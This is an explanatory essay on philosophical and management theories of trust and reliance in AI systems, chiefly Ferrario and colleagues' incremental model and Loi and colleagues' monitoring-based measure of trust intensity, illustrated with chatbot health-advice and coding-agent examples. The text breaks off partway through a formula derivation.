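# How people come to trust AI systems: layered models of trust and reliance

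## What trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean

Trust in artificial intelligence is, roughly, people's readiness to depend on AI systems for things that matter to them, such as medical information or a credit decision, without checking each result. Philosophers, psychologists, management scholars and computer scientists study how this readiness arises, when a system deserves it, and whether a machine can be trusted at all. They took most of their terms from work on trust between people, where definitions were already unsettled. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) describes a "context-specific plethora of definitions". In nearly all of the work, the trustor is the one who trusts, and the trustee is the person or system being trusted.

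A woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure has a headache. She asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen, reads that an occasional dose is fine, and swallows one. This episode contains four different things, though in ordinary speech we would call almost all of it trust. Swallowing the pill is reliance, because she is acting on the assumption that the answer is right. Trust is her willingness to depend on the chatbot for this kind of question. It is an attitude, so she would still have it if the headache passed and she took nothing. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the chatbot, above all its accuracy about drug interactions, that give her good reason to rely on it without checking. Perceived trustworthiness is what she believes about those properties, and that belief may come from a friend, a brand name or the fluency of the prose.

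Trust, reliance and trustworthiness do not always occur together. Late at night, with no pharmacy open, a person may rely on a chatbot for advice about a medicine despite real misgivings. She may also dismiss a chatbot that is very good on medicines. How good it is has to be measured, whatever she thinks of it. Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about 50 of the most commonly used medicines and compared its answers with a reference database for patients. Mean accuracy was 88.7% and mean completeness 76.7%. These figures describe a 2024 system and are no guide to current ones. The gap between them matters because an answer can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one warning that applies to the person asking.

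Researchers call the match between a person's trust or reliance and what the system can do calibration. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires more than a correct overall opinion of the system. Suppose a chatbot answers nine out of ten drug questions correctly. A user who expects that accuracy and follows all ten answers has a well-calibrated expectation but still over-relies once. To avoid this, she would have to recognise the wrong answer.

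### Reliance and the extra factor

Philosophers usually start from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trust from reliance. In one of her examples, shoppers learn that someone has deliberately poisoned food at the local shop, and may have no choice but to keep buying there. Their trust has gone, but they rely on the security guards to deter poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. In another, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will towards them. People who trust, Baier writes, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". She first defines trust as accepted vulnerability to ill will, or a lack of good will, that the trustor thinks possible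 but does not expect.

Later writers treated the possibility of betrayal as the distinguishing feature of trust. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that most of them have dropped the words "or at least let down", which set a weaker condition. The omission matters because a person can feel let down by a forgetful friend without accusing him of betrayal.

Richard Holton argued in a 1994 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses at length, that I can rely on something happening by planning on the supposition that it will, even if I don't believe it will. The woman with the headache can therefore rely on the chatbot while doubting it. Holton's point also explains how someone who relies can feel exposed, which would be hard to understand if relying required certainty.

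Most philosophers accept some version of the idea that trust is, as Katherine Hawley puts it, reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about what that factor is.

The least demanding account of trust adds to reliance only a belief that the trustee will do what the trustor is counting on. Paul Faulkner calls this "predictive trust" and accepts it as a real variety of trust, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Critics reply that this account doesn't distinguish trusting a friend from expecting a chair to hold. Baier's account, which adds reliance on the trustee's good will, does distinguish them but faces two objections. We seem able to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. And a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting anyone, so reliance on good will cannot be enough for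 trust.

Hawley proposed commitment instead. Her example is a colleague who misjudges quantities and always brings too much lunch, so that I come to rely on him for leftovers. I have no complaint on the day he brings less. But if we regularly eat together, and he tells me what he plans to bring tomorrow and hears how much I look forward to it, he owes me an apology if he turns up with nothing. On Hawley's account, his motive doesn't matter, so long as he has the commitment and meets it. Her account also explains distrust better than good will does, since I can distrust a careless man who bears me no malice. Andrew Kirton found a counterexample in the story of an enlisted sailor who was struggling in the water after his ship had sunk. The officers were safe on lifeboats, so he trusted the rescue crew to ignore their duty to save officers first. He felt betrayed when the crew kept to their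 duty, even though he had trusted them to break a commitment rather than meet one.

No definition of trust is generally accepted, and the proposed definitions differ greatly in what they require of the trustee. A definition that treats trust as a prediction can apply to a chatbot, but one based on good will or commitment requires a trustee who can have them. Philosophers therefore dispute whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it.

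A few authors reject the formula itself. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* starts from the observation that we rely on things when it is worth our while, but do not trust for that sort of reason. A closed pharmacy is a good reason to rely on the chatbot tonight, but no reason to trust it. The paper explains this by treating reliance as an action and trust as a belief held from the "participant stance", Holton's term for treating someone as a responsible person rather than as an object. Trust is then a reason for relying, not a kind of relying. *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust* (2024) also denies that trust is a form of reliance, and treats it instead as a belief about a hypothetical case in which the trustor did rely. The ibuprofen case supports these critics on this point, since the woman has an attitude to the chatbot before she takes any ibuprofen.

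### Willingness to be vulnerable

Management research drew a similar distinction for practical reasons. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote about workplaces where self-directed teams were replacing direct supervision. They criticized earlier studies for confusing trust with its causes and effects, and defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of ...". The trustor expects the other party to do something important to her, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not she can monitor or control that party.

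A supervisor's willingness to rely on an employee exposes her to risk only when she acts on it, for example by handing the employee an important account. Mayer and colleagues call this step "risk taking in relationship". They propose that people compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and act if the trust is greater. So the same level of trust might lead the woman to take one ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice but not to stop taking her blood pressure tablets.

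On their account, a trustor judges the other party on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence within some domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A person can be strong in one and weak in another. In their example, a junior colleague considers confiding a mistake to a mentor. A mentor who knows the company well may have no particular attachment to her and may use the information for the company's benefit. One who is fond of her but politically clumsy may tell the wrong people and damage her career. The trustor relies on her own perception of all three qualities, so they are grounds of perceived trustworthiness, and she can be mistaken about any of them. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything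 about the trustee.

Baier considers good will part of what trust is. Mayer and colleagues, who are management scholars, treat benevolence as one of several causes of trust, so someone may trust another person to a meaningful degree while seeing little benevolence in them. Their version is easier to apply to software, because a user can judge a chatbot on its ability and the company behind it on benevolence and integrity.

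They did not intend the definition for software. It covers only a party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition". They say a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, because he is not making himself vulnerable to another party. They also argue that predictability is not enough for trust. An employee can predict that her boss will punish whoever brings bad news, so she keeps it to herself.

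### Belief or disposition, and trust to do what

Theories of trust also differ on whether trust requires a belief or can consist of something else, such as willingness. Cognitive accounts hold that trust is, or requires, a belief about the trustee or an assessment of how reliable it is. Non-cognitive accounts require neither. As Ferrario and colleagues classify them, these accounts identify trust with some other mental state, such as an intention to rely, or with a disposition to behave in a certain way. Other philosophers, including Karen Jones, have proposed that trust is an emotion-like optimism.

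On cognitive accounts, trusting someone involves believing that they are trustworthy. This can explain why it seems impossible to trust someone you believe is untrustworthy, because you would have to hold contradictory beliefs. It can also distinguish trust from wishful hope. Someone who lends £100 to a relative with a terrible record of repayment may very much hope to get the money back, but she lost her trust in him years ago because she stopped believing he was trustworthy.

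Others object that trusting someone is different from believing they are trustworthy. Parents may lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to abuse it, because being trusted may make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and it seems to lack the belief. People also readily say that an infant trusts its mother, though it can hardly have a view of her reliability. Someone can also have the belief without trusting, as when a person is convinced that a colleague is trustworthy but can't stop suspecting him.

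I take these cases to show that a willingness to rely on something and a belief that it is trustworthy can each occur without the other. Ferrario and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and keep both concepts, calling them simple trust and reflective trust. The distinction matters for AI because many users depend on a system daily without having formed a considered opinion of it.

Most philosophers hold that trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a friend you might trust on microbiology but never to post a letter. In Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C, which helps identify failures that involve neither incompetence nor malice. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has taken on more than the parents entrusted to her, and is to that extent untrustworthy, even if she meant well.

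Some philosophers think that the two-place form, in which A simply trusts B, is more basic. Faulkner argues from the infant, who trusts without having a particular task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton argue from love and friendship, since nobody analyses love as loving someone for some purpose. The three-place form, in which A trusts B to do something, is more useful for judging AI systems, because people can ask the same chatbot about tax, grammar and ibuprofen, and good experience with grammar is poor evidence about drugs. The task also needs careful description, because a chatbot may deserve trust to answer a complete question but not to notice that a question is incomplete. In a study of health advice covered by The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), about half of the mistakes seemed to come from the participants, who had left out relevant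 symptoms or typed too little.

### A trustee that users cannot inspect and that changes

All of these accounts assume that the trustor can judge the trustee, and that the trustee stays recognisably the same over time. Both assumptions are harder to make about AI systems. Ferrario and colleagues describe the difficulty of judging these systems with two terms from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. A model is inscrutable when even someone who can examine it directly may fail to understand it. It is nonintuitive when it relies on statistical relationships that make no sense to people, as when an insurer's model sets a customer's premium using a correlation that she can follow but sees no reason for. Ferrario and colleagues doubt that ordinary users care much about inscrutability, which is more a problem for engineers, and think that nonintuitive results matter more to society. In the ibuprofen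 case, the woman cannot trace how the chatbot reached its answer, so she has to judge its ability by other signs.

Retraining makes the problem worse because B in the formula is no longer fixed. Developers update their models, some of them continuously as new data arrive, so the same person may get a different result on a different day, and an explanation of last month's result may not hold for this month's. Ferrario and colleagues call this a challenge to the "identifiability" of AI systems.

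In reply to the health study, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had since phased out the model in question and that its current models were significantly better at health questions, citing internal data. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports a similar reply about a study of an older ChatGPT. If the company is right, people who learned caution from the older model may now under-rely on its successor. Good experiences with an older model can also mislead, because an update can introduce new faults along with improvements.

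Ferrario and colleagues go further and suggest that a program that learns cannot be as trustworthy as one that does not, unless someone controls the learning sufficiently. They do not argue the point at length, and it seems too strong. A retrained model may make fewer errors about drugs than the version it replaced, and so give a patient better reason to rely on it. But she loses part of her evidence with each update, because her experience was with the earlier version.

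## The incremental model: simple, reflective and paradigmatic trust

People can be willing to rely on something without believing that it is trustworthy, and vice versa, so Ferrario and colleagues include both the willingness and the belief in their model of trust, published online in 2019 and in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* in 2020. Simple trust is the willingness, reflective trust is the belief, and paradigmatic trust, a fuller kind, combines them. They intend these definitions to apply to both people and machines.

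### Relying without checking

The definitions use five variables. X is the trustor, Y is the trustee, A is the action Y is to perform, G is the goal of X's that the action serves, and C is the context. In the ibuprofen case, X is the woman with the headache, Y is the chatbot, A is answering her question about the two drugs, and G is to get rid of the headache safely. C covers all the circumstances of the question, such as the hour and whether a pharmacy is open. The action and the goal are separate variables because a person can trust a system to serve one goal without knowing whether it serves another.

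X *simply trusts* Y when X is willing to rely on Y to do A for the sake of G, and plans to do so without deliberately seeking or processing further information about whether Y can do A. The paper's term for seeking such information is *control*. Information that X already has does not count as "further". If the woman compared the chatbot's answers with her medicine leaflets last month, but today asks it a question and takes her medicine as it says without checking further, she simply trusts it today.

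Simple trust is an intention of the trustor and requires no beliefs about the trustee. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone also treat the most basic kind of trust as an attitude towards the trustee, but in their theory that attitude is made up of beliefs. The definition of simple trust also covers trust that seems to involve no particular task. On this account, trusting a friend in general means relying on him without control for a large range of actions.

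Ferrario and colleagues distinguish contingent from structural causes of not checking. Contingent causes are shortages of time or capacity, as when a manager with a deadline hands a task to a new colleague she has had no chance to assess. Structural causes are limits on what the trustor can find out. A small child cannot assess its mother, and a tourist who does not speak the language can only follow a stranger's hand gestures towards the hotel. Users of AI systems face both kinds. With ten more minutes, the woman could have compared the chatbot's answer with a leaflet, but no amount of extra time would let her examine how its developers trained it.

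Simple trust is an intention towards Y, so X presumably has to know that Y is there. The paper notes that most people who use products containing AI are unaware of the AI or have no real alternative. A reader who does not know that an algorithm chose her news depends on the algorithm, but it is hard to see how she could be willing to depend on it.

### Believing that a system deserves it

Simple trust comes first because the definition of trustworthiness depends on it. Y is trustworthy, for X, to do A for the sake of G when Y has properties that are objective reasons for X to simply trust it. The definition doesn't specify these properties, which might be an accountant's competence, a mother's affection or a chatbot's accuracy about drugs. They could include Baier's good will and Hawley's commitment, but neither is required, so software can be trustworthy.

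X *reflectively trusts* Y when X believes that Y is trustworthy for the task and the goal. The belief may be false, or X may have picked it up from an advertisement. It is measured by X's confidence, the subjective probability that X gives to it. The authors link this to the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defined trust itself as a level of subjective probability. X's confidence is about whether Y deserves unchecked reliance, not whether Y's next answer is right. A patient might expect a chatbot to err one time in twenty and be almost certain that this is good enough for questions about headaches.

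*Paradigmatic trust* is simple and reflective trust together: X believes that Y is trustworthy and is willing to rely on it without control. The authors think that most people have this in mind when they talk about trust. They do not require it to be rational, since the belief may rest on nothing much. Belief and willingness can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations:

| | X believes that Y is trustworthy | X does not believe that Y is trustworthy |
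|---|---|---|
| **X is willing to rely on Y without control** | Paradigmatic trust | Deviant simple trust |
| **X is not willing to rely on Y without control** | Deviant reflective trust | No trust |

"Deviant" here means only that one half of paradigmatic trust is missing. The tourist who follows the stranger's gestures has deviant simple trust if he has no belief about the stranger's merits. The paper's example of deviant reflective trust is two co-workers whose countries have been at war. From their work together, each concludes that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an instinctive suspicion. Unconscious racism and sexism can have the same effect. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) describes an imaginary lung specialist who also fits this description, although it uses the example in an argument about efficiency. He knows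 that his AI system reads X-rays well, yet he keeps going back to the documentation and interrupting colleagues for second opinions, because "you can never be too sure".

The right-hand column of the table includes both a user who has never thought about whether a chatbot is any good and a user who is convinced that it is bad, since neither believes that it is trustworthy. If both follow its advice unchecked, both have deviant simple trust, though the second user is acting against her own judgement.

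### Taddeo's e-trust and the missing guarantee

Several parts of the model come from earlier work on e-trust, which is trust in digital settings or trust that involves artificial agents. The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) starts with the simplest case, a system that contains only software, in which buyer programs trade with seller programs. Before a purchase, the buyer divides the number of times the seller has succeeded at similar tasks by the number of times it has tried, and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that delegating the task is likely to work out better for the buyer than doing it itself. If the seller passes, the buyer goes ahead without supervising it. The score covers the seller's work for all buyers, so the two programs don't need to have dealt with each other before. Buyers can still trade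 with a seller that has no record, but they don't yet e-trust it.

Taddeo treats the purchase as the relation between buyer and seller, and e-trust as a property of that relation rather than a relation itself. The property is that the purchase takes the buyer less effort. In a later example, Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed. Because Bob trusts her, he looks for another shop instead of walking there to check. Their conversation is the relation, and trust changes how it goes. Taddeo also gives a formula for the level of e-trust, y = (1 − 2x)³, where x is the share of its resources that the trustor uses. The level is 1 when the trustor uses none, 0 when it uses half, and −1, complete distrust, when it uses all of them.

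She argues for treating trust as a property because otherwise anyone who trusted a seller on eBay would also have to trust him as a lawyer or an astronaut. This is a good objection to treating trust as a relation between only two parties, but it doesn't apply to the relation that Ferrario and colleagues use, which also includes the task.

They keep Taddeo's ideas that trust means delegating without supervision and that a trustor can believe a trustee is trustworthy without considering feelings or moral duties. But Taddeo calls trustworthiness a "guarantee" that the trustee will act as expected without supervision, and they find this implausible because people rarely have guarantees. In their view, the trustor merely believes, with some confidence, that the trustee will do well enough to make unchecked reliance worthwhile. Their standard therefore includes everything that meets Taddeo's, along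 with many things that don't.

Besides the success rate, the authors list the benefit of success, the harm of failure and the cost of control as factors in whether unchecked reliance is worthwhile. Suppose an AI system sorts a firm's receipts and gets nine out of ten right. Each correct one saves £2 of work, each error costs £5 to put right, and a check that would catch and correct every error costs £1 a receipt. The firm gains £1.30 a receipt on average without checks (0.9 × £2 − 0.1 × £5) and £1 with checks, so it does better without them. If an error cost £50, the firm would lose £3.20 a receipt without checks and still gain £1 with them. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but the firm has good reason to rely on it unchecked only when an error costs £5.

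Ferrario and colleagues disagree with Taddeo about certainty less than her word "guarantee" suggests. She bases the guarantee on a track record, accepts that the trustor still runs a low risk, and considers risks and advantages when she sets the threshold. Their other reason for departing from her is stronger, because a person may trust instinctively, without any belief about trustworthiness. One of her own examples supports them. She compares two customers who both let a bank pay their bills. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen every bill paid so far. The other picked a bank indiscriminately because he did not want to think about bills. Taddeo says that they differ in how they assess the bank's trustworthiness, but the second, gullible customer has not assessed it, and her general definition of trust requires him to consider the bank trustworthy. His trust fits easily into the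 incremental model as deviant simple trust.

### The same system, trusted for one goal and not another

In the paper's main example, a company hires consultants to help launch a product built around an AI system, such as health insurance that uses data from wearable devices or marketing based on credit card records. The company's project manager, Alyssa, trusts the consultants' manager, Bob, paradigmatically because he has a good record of delivering this kind of work. Her company examined the consultants closely in the past, but her trust can still be paradigmatic as long as she is not checking them this time. Bob is less sure of Charles, a young data scientist. Bob's director recommended Charles, but the director's recommendations have not always turned out well, so Bob will rely on Charles only under close supervision.

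Diana is the senior data scientist who helped build the system. One of its goals is to make reliable predictions about individual customers. She has paradigmatic trust in the system because she understands how it does this, believes on good grounds that it does it well, and is willing to use it without more testing. If the model were inscrutable, even Diana might want to pay for monitoring, and then she would have little trust in it.

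The system is also supposed to serve the company's overall business goals. Diana does not know the insurance market or the company's strategy, and it is not her job to learn them. She has no belief about whether the system will help the company, but she goes along with it because the consultancy has to do business. She therefore has deviant simple trust in the system for that goal. The trustor and the system are the same in both cases, and only G has changed. If someone asked Diana whether she trusts the system without saying for what, her answer would fit only one of the goals.

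The same table applies to coding agents, which came after the paper. These AI systems take a request in ordinary language, edit a program's files and run the program to see whether it works. Suppose four people each ask the same agent to fix an error in how an online shop calculates sales tax.

Priya, an engineer, has reviewed dozens of the agent's changes to this shop's code and found them sound. She accepts the new one without reading it, and her trust is paradigmatic. Tom owns a shop and cannot read code. He has never wondered how good the agent is, but he publishes the fix at once because he is losing orders. He has deviant simple trust, with a structural cause (he could not check the code) and a contingent one (he is in a hurry). Marta has seen the same record as Priya and agrees that further checking is a waste of time, but she cannot bring herself to accept a change she has not read.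 She has deviant reflective trust. Jonas tests everything the agent writes because he thinks it is careless about tax. He belongs in the cell for no trust, even though he uses the agent every day.

Priya is harder to classify if her employer requires a person to review every change. She is willing to skip the review but doesn't plan to, because she isn't allowed to. The table's row labels mention only willingness, so under them she still has paradigmatic trust. But the definition of simple trust also requires a plan to rely without control, which puts her in the same cell as Marta. The row labels seem closer to the intended meaning, since an employer's rule is no evidence of Priya's attitude. Ferrario now holds a similar view of the lung specialist, who could rely on his system with a high level of trust even though his hospital requires him to carry out checks.

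### Reasons for trusting, and the babysitter hired out of need

Ferrario and colleagues distinguish pragmatic from epistemic reasons for trust. X has a pragmatic reason to trust Y if trusting Y would make X better off, and an epistemic reason if there is evidence that Y is trustworthy. Both kinds can be objective, when they are facts, or subjective, when they follow from what X believes. Tom has an objective pragmatic reason to skip the code review if skipping it saves him money, and a subjective one if he only thinks it does. The agent's accuracy on tax code is an objective epistemic reason to trust it, while a manager who wrongly believes it is accurate has a subjective one.

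The most common pragmatic reason to trust an AI system without checking it is the effort that checking takes. To examine a system properly, ordinary users would have to study computer science and applied mathematics, and few of them would be better off for it. They also have weaker evidence about the system than experts do. So the people with the least evidence that a system deserves their trust often gain the most from not examining it.

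In another of the paper's examples, a police department has a pragmatic reason to trust face recognition software because the software frees its staff for more valuable work. Pragmatic reasons of this type concern only the trustor's own interests, so harm to someone the software misidentifies does not weaken the department's reason unless it also harms the department's interests.

A single fact can be a reason of both kinds. Suppose X can afford only one AI system and has no means of checking it. That is a pragmatic reason to rely on it unchecked. If, on reflection, she also accepts it as a good reason, she believes that the system is worth relying on unchecked in her circumstances, which is reflective trust. She may believe this and still wish she were not in that position. In the incremental model, her lack of options can therefore be a reason both to rely on the system and to trust it,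 whereas on the participant-stance view it is only a reason to rely on it.

To limit this problem, the authors distinguish relative from absolute trustworthiness. A family deep in debt urgently needs childcare and hires a babysitter they know nothing about. She is trustworthy relative to them because they have no better option. A good babysitter is trustworthy in the absolute sense, since even very rich parents would have reason to leave her alone with their child. The case comes from the philosopher Philip Nickel, who used it against accounts of trust that leave out moral expectations, arguing that we do not blame a babysitter chosen out of necessity. The authors think that the case lacks absolute trustworthiness, and that they can explain this without bringing morality into the definition.

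In the same way, a cheap, inaccurate AI system can be trustworthy for a company that has to cut costs but not for one that can pay a team of more accurate people. So a system is not necessarily good just because some users have good reason to trust it. The authors therefore conclude that relative trustworthiness is not a meaningful moral goal. They argue that it is often better to improve the alternatives, even if people then lose their reasons to trust the systems they use now.

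Their conclusion looks even stronger when a company controls the alternatives. If a bank closes its telephone helpline, its customers have a new reason to rely on its chatbot without checking its answers. This makes the chatbot more trustworthy relative to them, even though its answers are no better. A regulator who asked only whether customers had good reason to trust the chatbot would have to count the closure as an improvement.

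Absolute trustworthiness is a better goal, but it is less fixed than its name implies. An absolutely trustworthy AI system is one that even companies with many options have reason to trust, and those options change over time. For example, a system that the richest firm had reason to trust in 2019 may be one that nobody would choose today.

In *How much do you trust me?*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) find a difficulty in their 2019 definition of trustworthiness. They describe someone who misunderstands feedback and forgets advice, but who can do simple jobs passably. Supervising him would waste money, so others have a good reason to rely on him without supervision, precisely because he is not trustworthy. If he were more conscientious, supervision would become worth the money. Yet being unteachable is a property that gives others an objective reason to leave him unchecked, which seems to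 be all that the 2019 definition requires. Loi and colleagues reply that the reasons must be of the right kind, meaning that leaving someone unchecked has to be a fitting response to qualities such as conscientiousness. They doubt that anyone can explain "fitting" here without using the concept of trust again.

### Objections to the model

The word "incremental" suggests that people move from simple trust to reflective and then to paradigmatic trust. The paper's description of the model as proceeding in "a finite sequence of steps" supports this reading, and Alyssa does come to trust the consultants after repeated good experience. In *Keep trusting!*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), who are critics of the approach, describe it as a process in time. In their summary, which draws on a 2021 restatement for medical AI, we first merely rely on a system while updating our beliefs about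 its performance, and we come to trust it when we keep relying on it but stop updating.

People can arrive at paradigmatic trust that way, but the definitions do not require it. The definitions build on one another logically. Trustworthiness is worthiness of simple trust, reflective trust is a belief in trustworthiness, and paradigmatic trust combines that belief with simple trust. People can begin anywhere in the table. The tourist trusts the stranger within a minute of meeting him. A hospital buyer who has read the test reports may trust a system reflectively before anyone has switched it on, and Tom may use his coding agent for years without forming a belief about whether it is trustworthy. The model therefore does not predict the order in which the kinds of trust appear, and a study of how trust grows could neither confirm nor refute it.

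The incremental model includes the psychological claim that both deviant forms occur. Ferrario and colleagues suggest that some end users have deviant simple trust in AI products because they know little data science and would find it burdensome to learn more. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it. A test would have to measure what users believe separately from how much they check, since a user who does not check might have either kind of simple trust.

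A survey testing the hypothesis would also need a cut-off for belief, which the model lacks. Under the model, an end user who weakly believes a system is trustworthy because she knows the company's brand has weak paradigmatic trust. But most people have at least a faint opinion of a famous company. If any degree of confidence counts as belief, very few users of its products have deviant simple trust, and if only strong confidence counts, a great many do. The survey could support or undermine the hypothesis depending on where the researchers set the cut-off.

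A more basic objection is that the definition of simple trust seems too broad. People who sit on a chair without inspecting it are willing to rely on it and do not plan to find out more about it, so they appear to simply trust it. If so, simple trust may be no more than reliance by someone who is not paying attention. Zanotti and colleagues similarly ask whether a lack of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance. They doubt that examples can settle the question, because philosophers disagree about which relations are cases of trust.

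One reply can be drawn from the 2019 paper, in which X and Y stand for interacting agents and an artificial agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. These conditions exclude the chair, but only by restricting what Y can be, and the sitter's state of mind stays the same. They would also exclude an old tax calculator that follows fixed rules, even if its users treated it just as they treat a chatbot.

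Loi and colleagues reply differently, by defining reliance more narrowly so that X relies on Y only if the two share the goal. Kant's neighbours did not rely on him in this sense, because he did not intend to help them tell the time. People do not rely on a chair in this sense either, because it has no goals. But it is hard to exclude the chair without also excluding the chatbot. If the chatbot has the goal of answering medical questions because its developers designed it to answer them, then a chair has the goal of holding people up because a carpenter designed it for that. The reply needs a sense of "goal" that fits current AI systems but not furniture, and the shared-goal condition does not provide one.

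Ferrario has since moved towards accepting the consequence. He writes that we rely on a ticket seller to process a ticket, on a microwave door to open and on the tide to rise, and that wherever there is reliance there is also some degree of trust. By that standard, people do trust their chairs. This is the most consistent of the three replies because it does not depend on separating agents from other things, which is hard to do with AI systems. However, trust in this sense cannot explain why people resent a friend who lets them down but not a chair that breaks, which is the difference Baier and Hawley set out to explain.

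## How much a person trusts: trust as reduced monitoring

In the incremental model, simple trust is all or nothing. Someone who plans any further checking, however brief, lacks it. Yet people say that they trust one colleague more than another, or that their trust in a new tool is growing. Four years after the incremental model appeared, Loi and colleagues proposed a way to quantify these differences. They treat trust as a quantity that belongs to a relation of reliance and depends on how much checking the trustor plans and how much she expects to gain. They call it the intensity of trust, to distinguish it from how many people someone trusts, or for how many purposes.

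### Monitoring, and reasons not to monitor

The idea that trusting means checking less is older than the theory. In a 2013 essay, which Loi and colleagues quote, Annette Baier wrote that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Her emphasis had changed since 1986, when she defined trust as accepted vulnerability, because leaving someone unchecked is only one way of being vulnerable to them.

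The philosopher Arnon Keren, in *Trust and Belief* (2014), explains why checking and trusting conflict. Suppose a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a full till. If she switches on a camera to watch him, she does not really trust him, even if she believes he is honest. Keren draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a *preemptive* reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. An officer's order, for example, gives a soldier a reason not to act on his own view of what would be best. On Keren's account, the employee's trustworthiness similarly gives the owner a reason to set aside the risk of theft when deciding whether to take precautions.

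The owner's motive therefore matters as much as what she does. If she films the employee only to make a training video, the filming doesn't mean she lacks trust in him. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to switch the camera on, she isn't monitoring him, but she doesn't trust him either.

Keren uses the same idea to explain why trust resists contrary evidence but often does not survive a close examination of its grounds. Looking for evidence is a precaution, so a person who trusts has a reason not to look, and one who insists on looking has already stopped trusting to some extent. In a chapter on epistemic trust, Keren applies this to believing what someone says, where trusting means declining to rely on other evidence about whether it is true. Two doctors who examine the same patient can check their opinions against each other's, but they cannot both knowingly accept a diagnosis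 purely on trust in each other, because then neither opinion would rest on the patient's symptoms. By this standard, a patient who asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer is taking a precaution against the first.

Loi and colleagues adopt Keren's opposition between trust and checking, but not all of Keren's theory. Keren holds that trusting a person requires believing, at least to a degree, that the person is trustworthy. Loi and colleagues require only that the trustor has some estimate of the chance of success. They also need something they can count, so they measure trust by how much the trustor plans to spend on monitoring.

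Their definition of monitoring, which comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone, covers whatever the trustor does to find out whether the trustee has succeeded and to put things right if it has not. This is broader than the "control" of Ferrario and colleagues, which covers only seeking and processing information. Reading a coding agent's changes counts as both, but rewriting a faulty line or sending the agent new instructions counts only as monitoring. Even a penalty counts as monitoring if the trustor imposes it herself and doing so takes some of her own resources.

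Monitoring, the newer concept, is narrower than control in one respect: it starts only once the trustor intends to rely on a particular party. Comparing reviews of five coding agents before choosing one would therefore count as control but not as monitoring.

In the theory, *m* is the cost, in money, of the monitoring that the trustor plans at the outset. In one example from the paper, a professor plans 30 hours of supervision for a doctoral dissertation, at an estimated cost of $30,000. If the student struggles and she spends twice that, *m* stays at $30,000 for this dissertation, though she may plan more for the next one. A long working relationship is therefore a series of separate acts of reliance, each with its own level of trust.

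### Stakes and the two axioms

The other ingredient is what the trustor stands to gain on balance, which the authors call the stakes:

S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

Here G is the trustor's gain if the trustee succeeds, L is her loss if it fails, and p(m) is the probability of success if she spends *m* on monitoring. All three are her own estimates and may be badly wrong. The stakes in this theory are the expected gain minus the expected loss, so a larger possible loss makes them lower, whereas in ordinary speech it would make them higher.

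Because monitoring usually makes success more likely, p is a function of the level of monitoring. The paper calls the whole function the trustee's *perceived reliability*, and its value at the planned level of monitoring the trustor's *confidence*. Planning more checks raises her confidence by moving her along the curve, while learning that the trustee is better than she thought raises the curve itself.

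Two axioms connect these quantities to trust:

- **M1:** with perceived reliability held fixed, the more X monitors Y, the less X trusts Y.
- **M2:** with monitoring held fixed, X trusts Y more if the stakes are greater.

M2 compares two people who plan the same checks on the same job, and it assigns more trust to the one who is more confident of success. G and L are held fixed in this comparison, so the stakes can rise only if confidence does. M2 therefore does not imply that people trust more whenever there is more money to be made.

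Under M1, more monitoring means less trust, even when it makes a person more confident in the outcome. A manager who doubles her inspections may become surer that the work will be done well, but she trusts her staff less.

Under the reduced-monitoring definition, trust can be compared only within the same context, which includes the goal, the possible gain and loss, the price of labour and equipment, and even how well people in a given culture respond to supervision. For example, $30,000 of a professor's time might give a student a 60% chance of finishing a good dissertation but only a 5% chance of publishing in a top journal. This restriction rules out many comparisons that people would like to make about AI. Researchers could not use trust scores to tell whether someone who asks a chatbot about headaches trusts AI more than someone who uses a coding agent at work.

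### From the axioms to a number

Many formulas could satisfy the axioms. Loi and colleagues choose one by making an assumption about what happens when the trustor plans a little more monitoring. Her trust *t* falls by an amount that depends on how much trust there was and is inversely proportional to the stakes:

dt/dm = −t^q / S(m)

An extra dollar spent on checking therefore reduces trust much less when the trustor expects to gain a lot than when she expects to gain little. The exponent *q* sets how the loss depends on the remaining trust. Since trust lies between 0 and 1, a higher *q* makes t^q smaller, so trust declines more slowly.

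To solve the equation, the authors set trust at 1 when there is no monitoring. They then add up the effect of each dollar from zero to the planned amount:

I(m) = ∫₀ᵐ dx / S(x)

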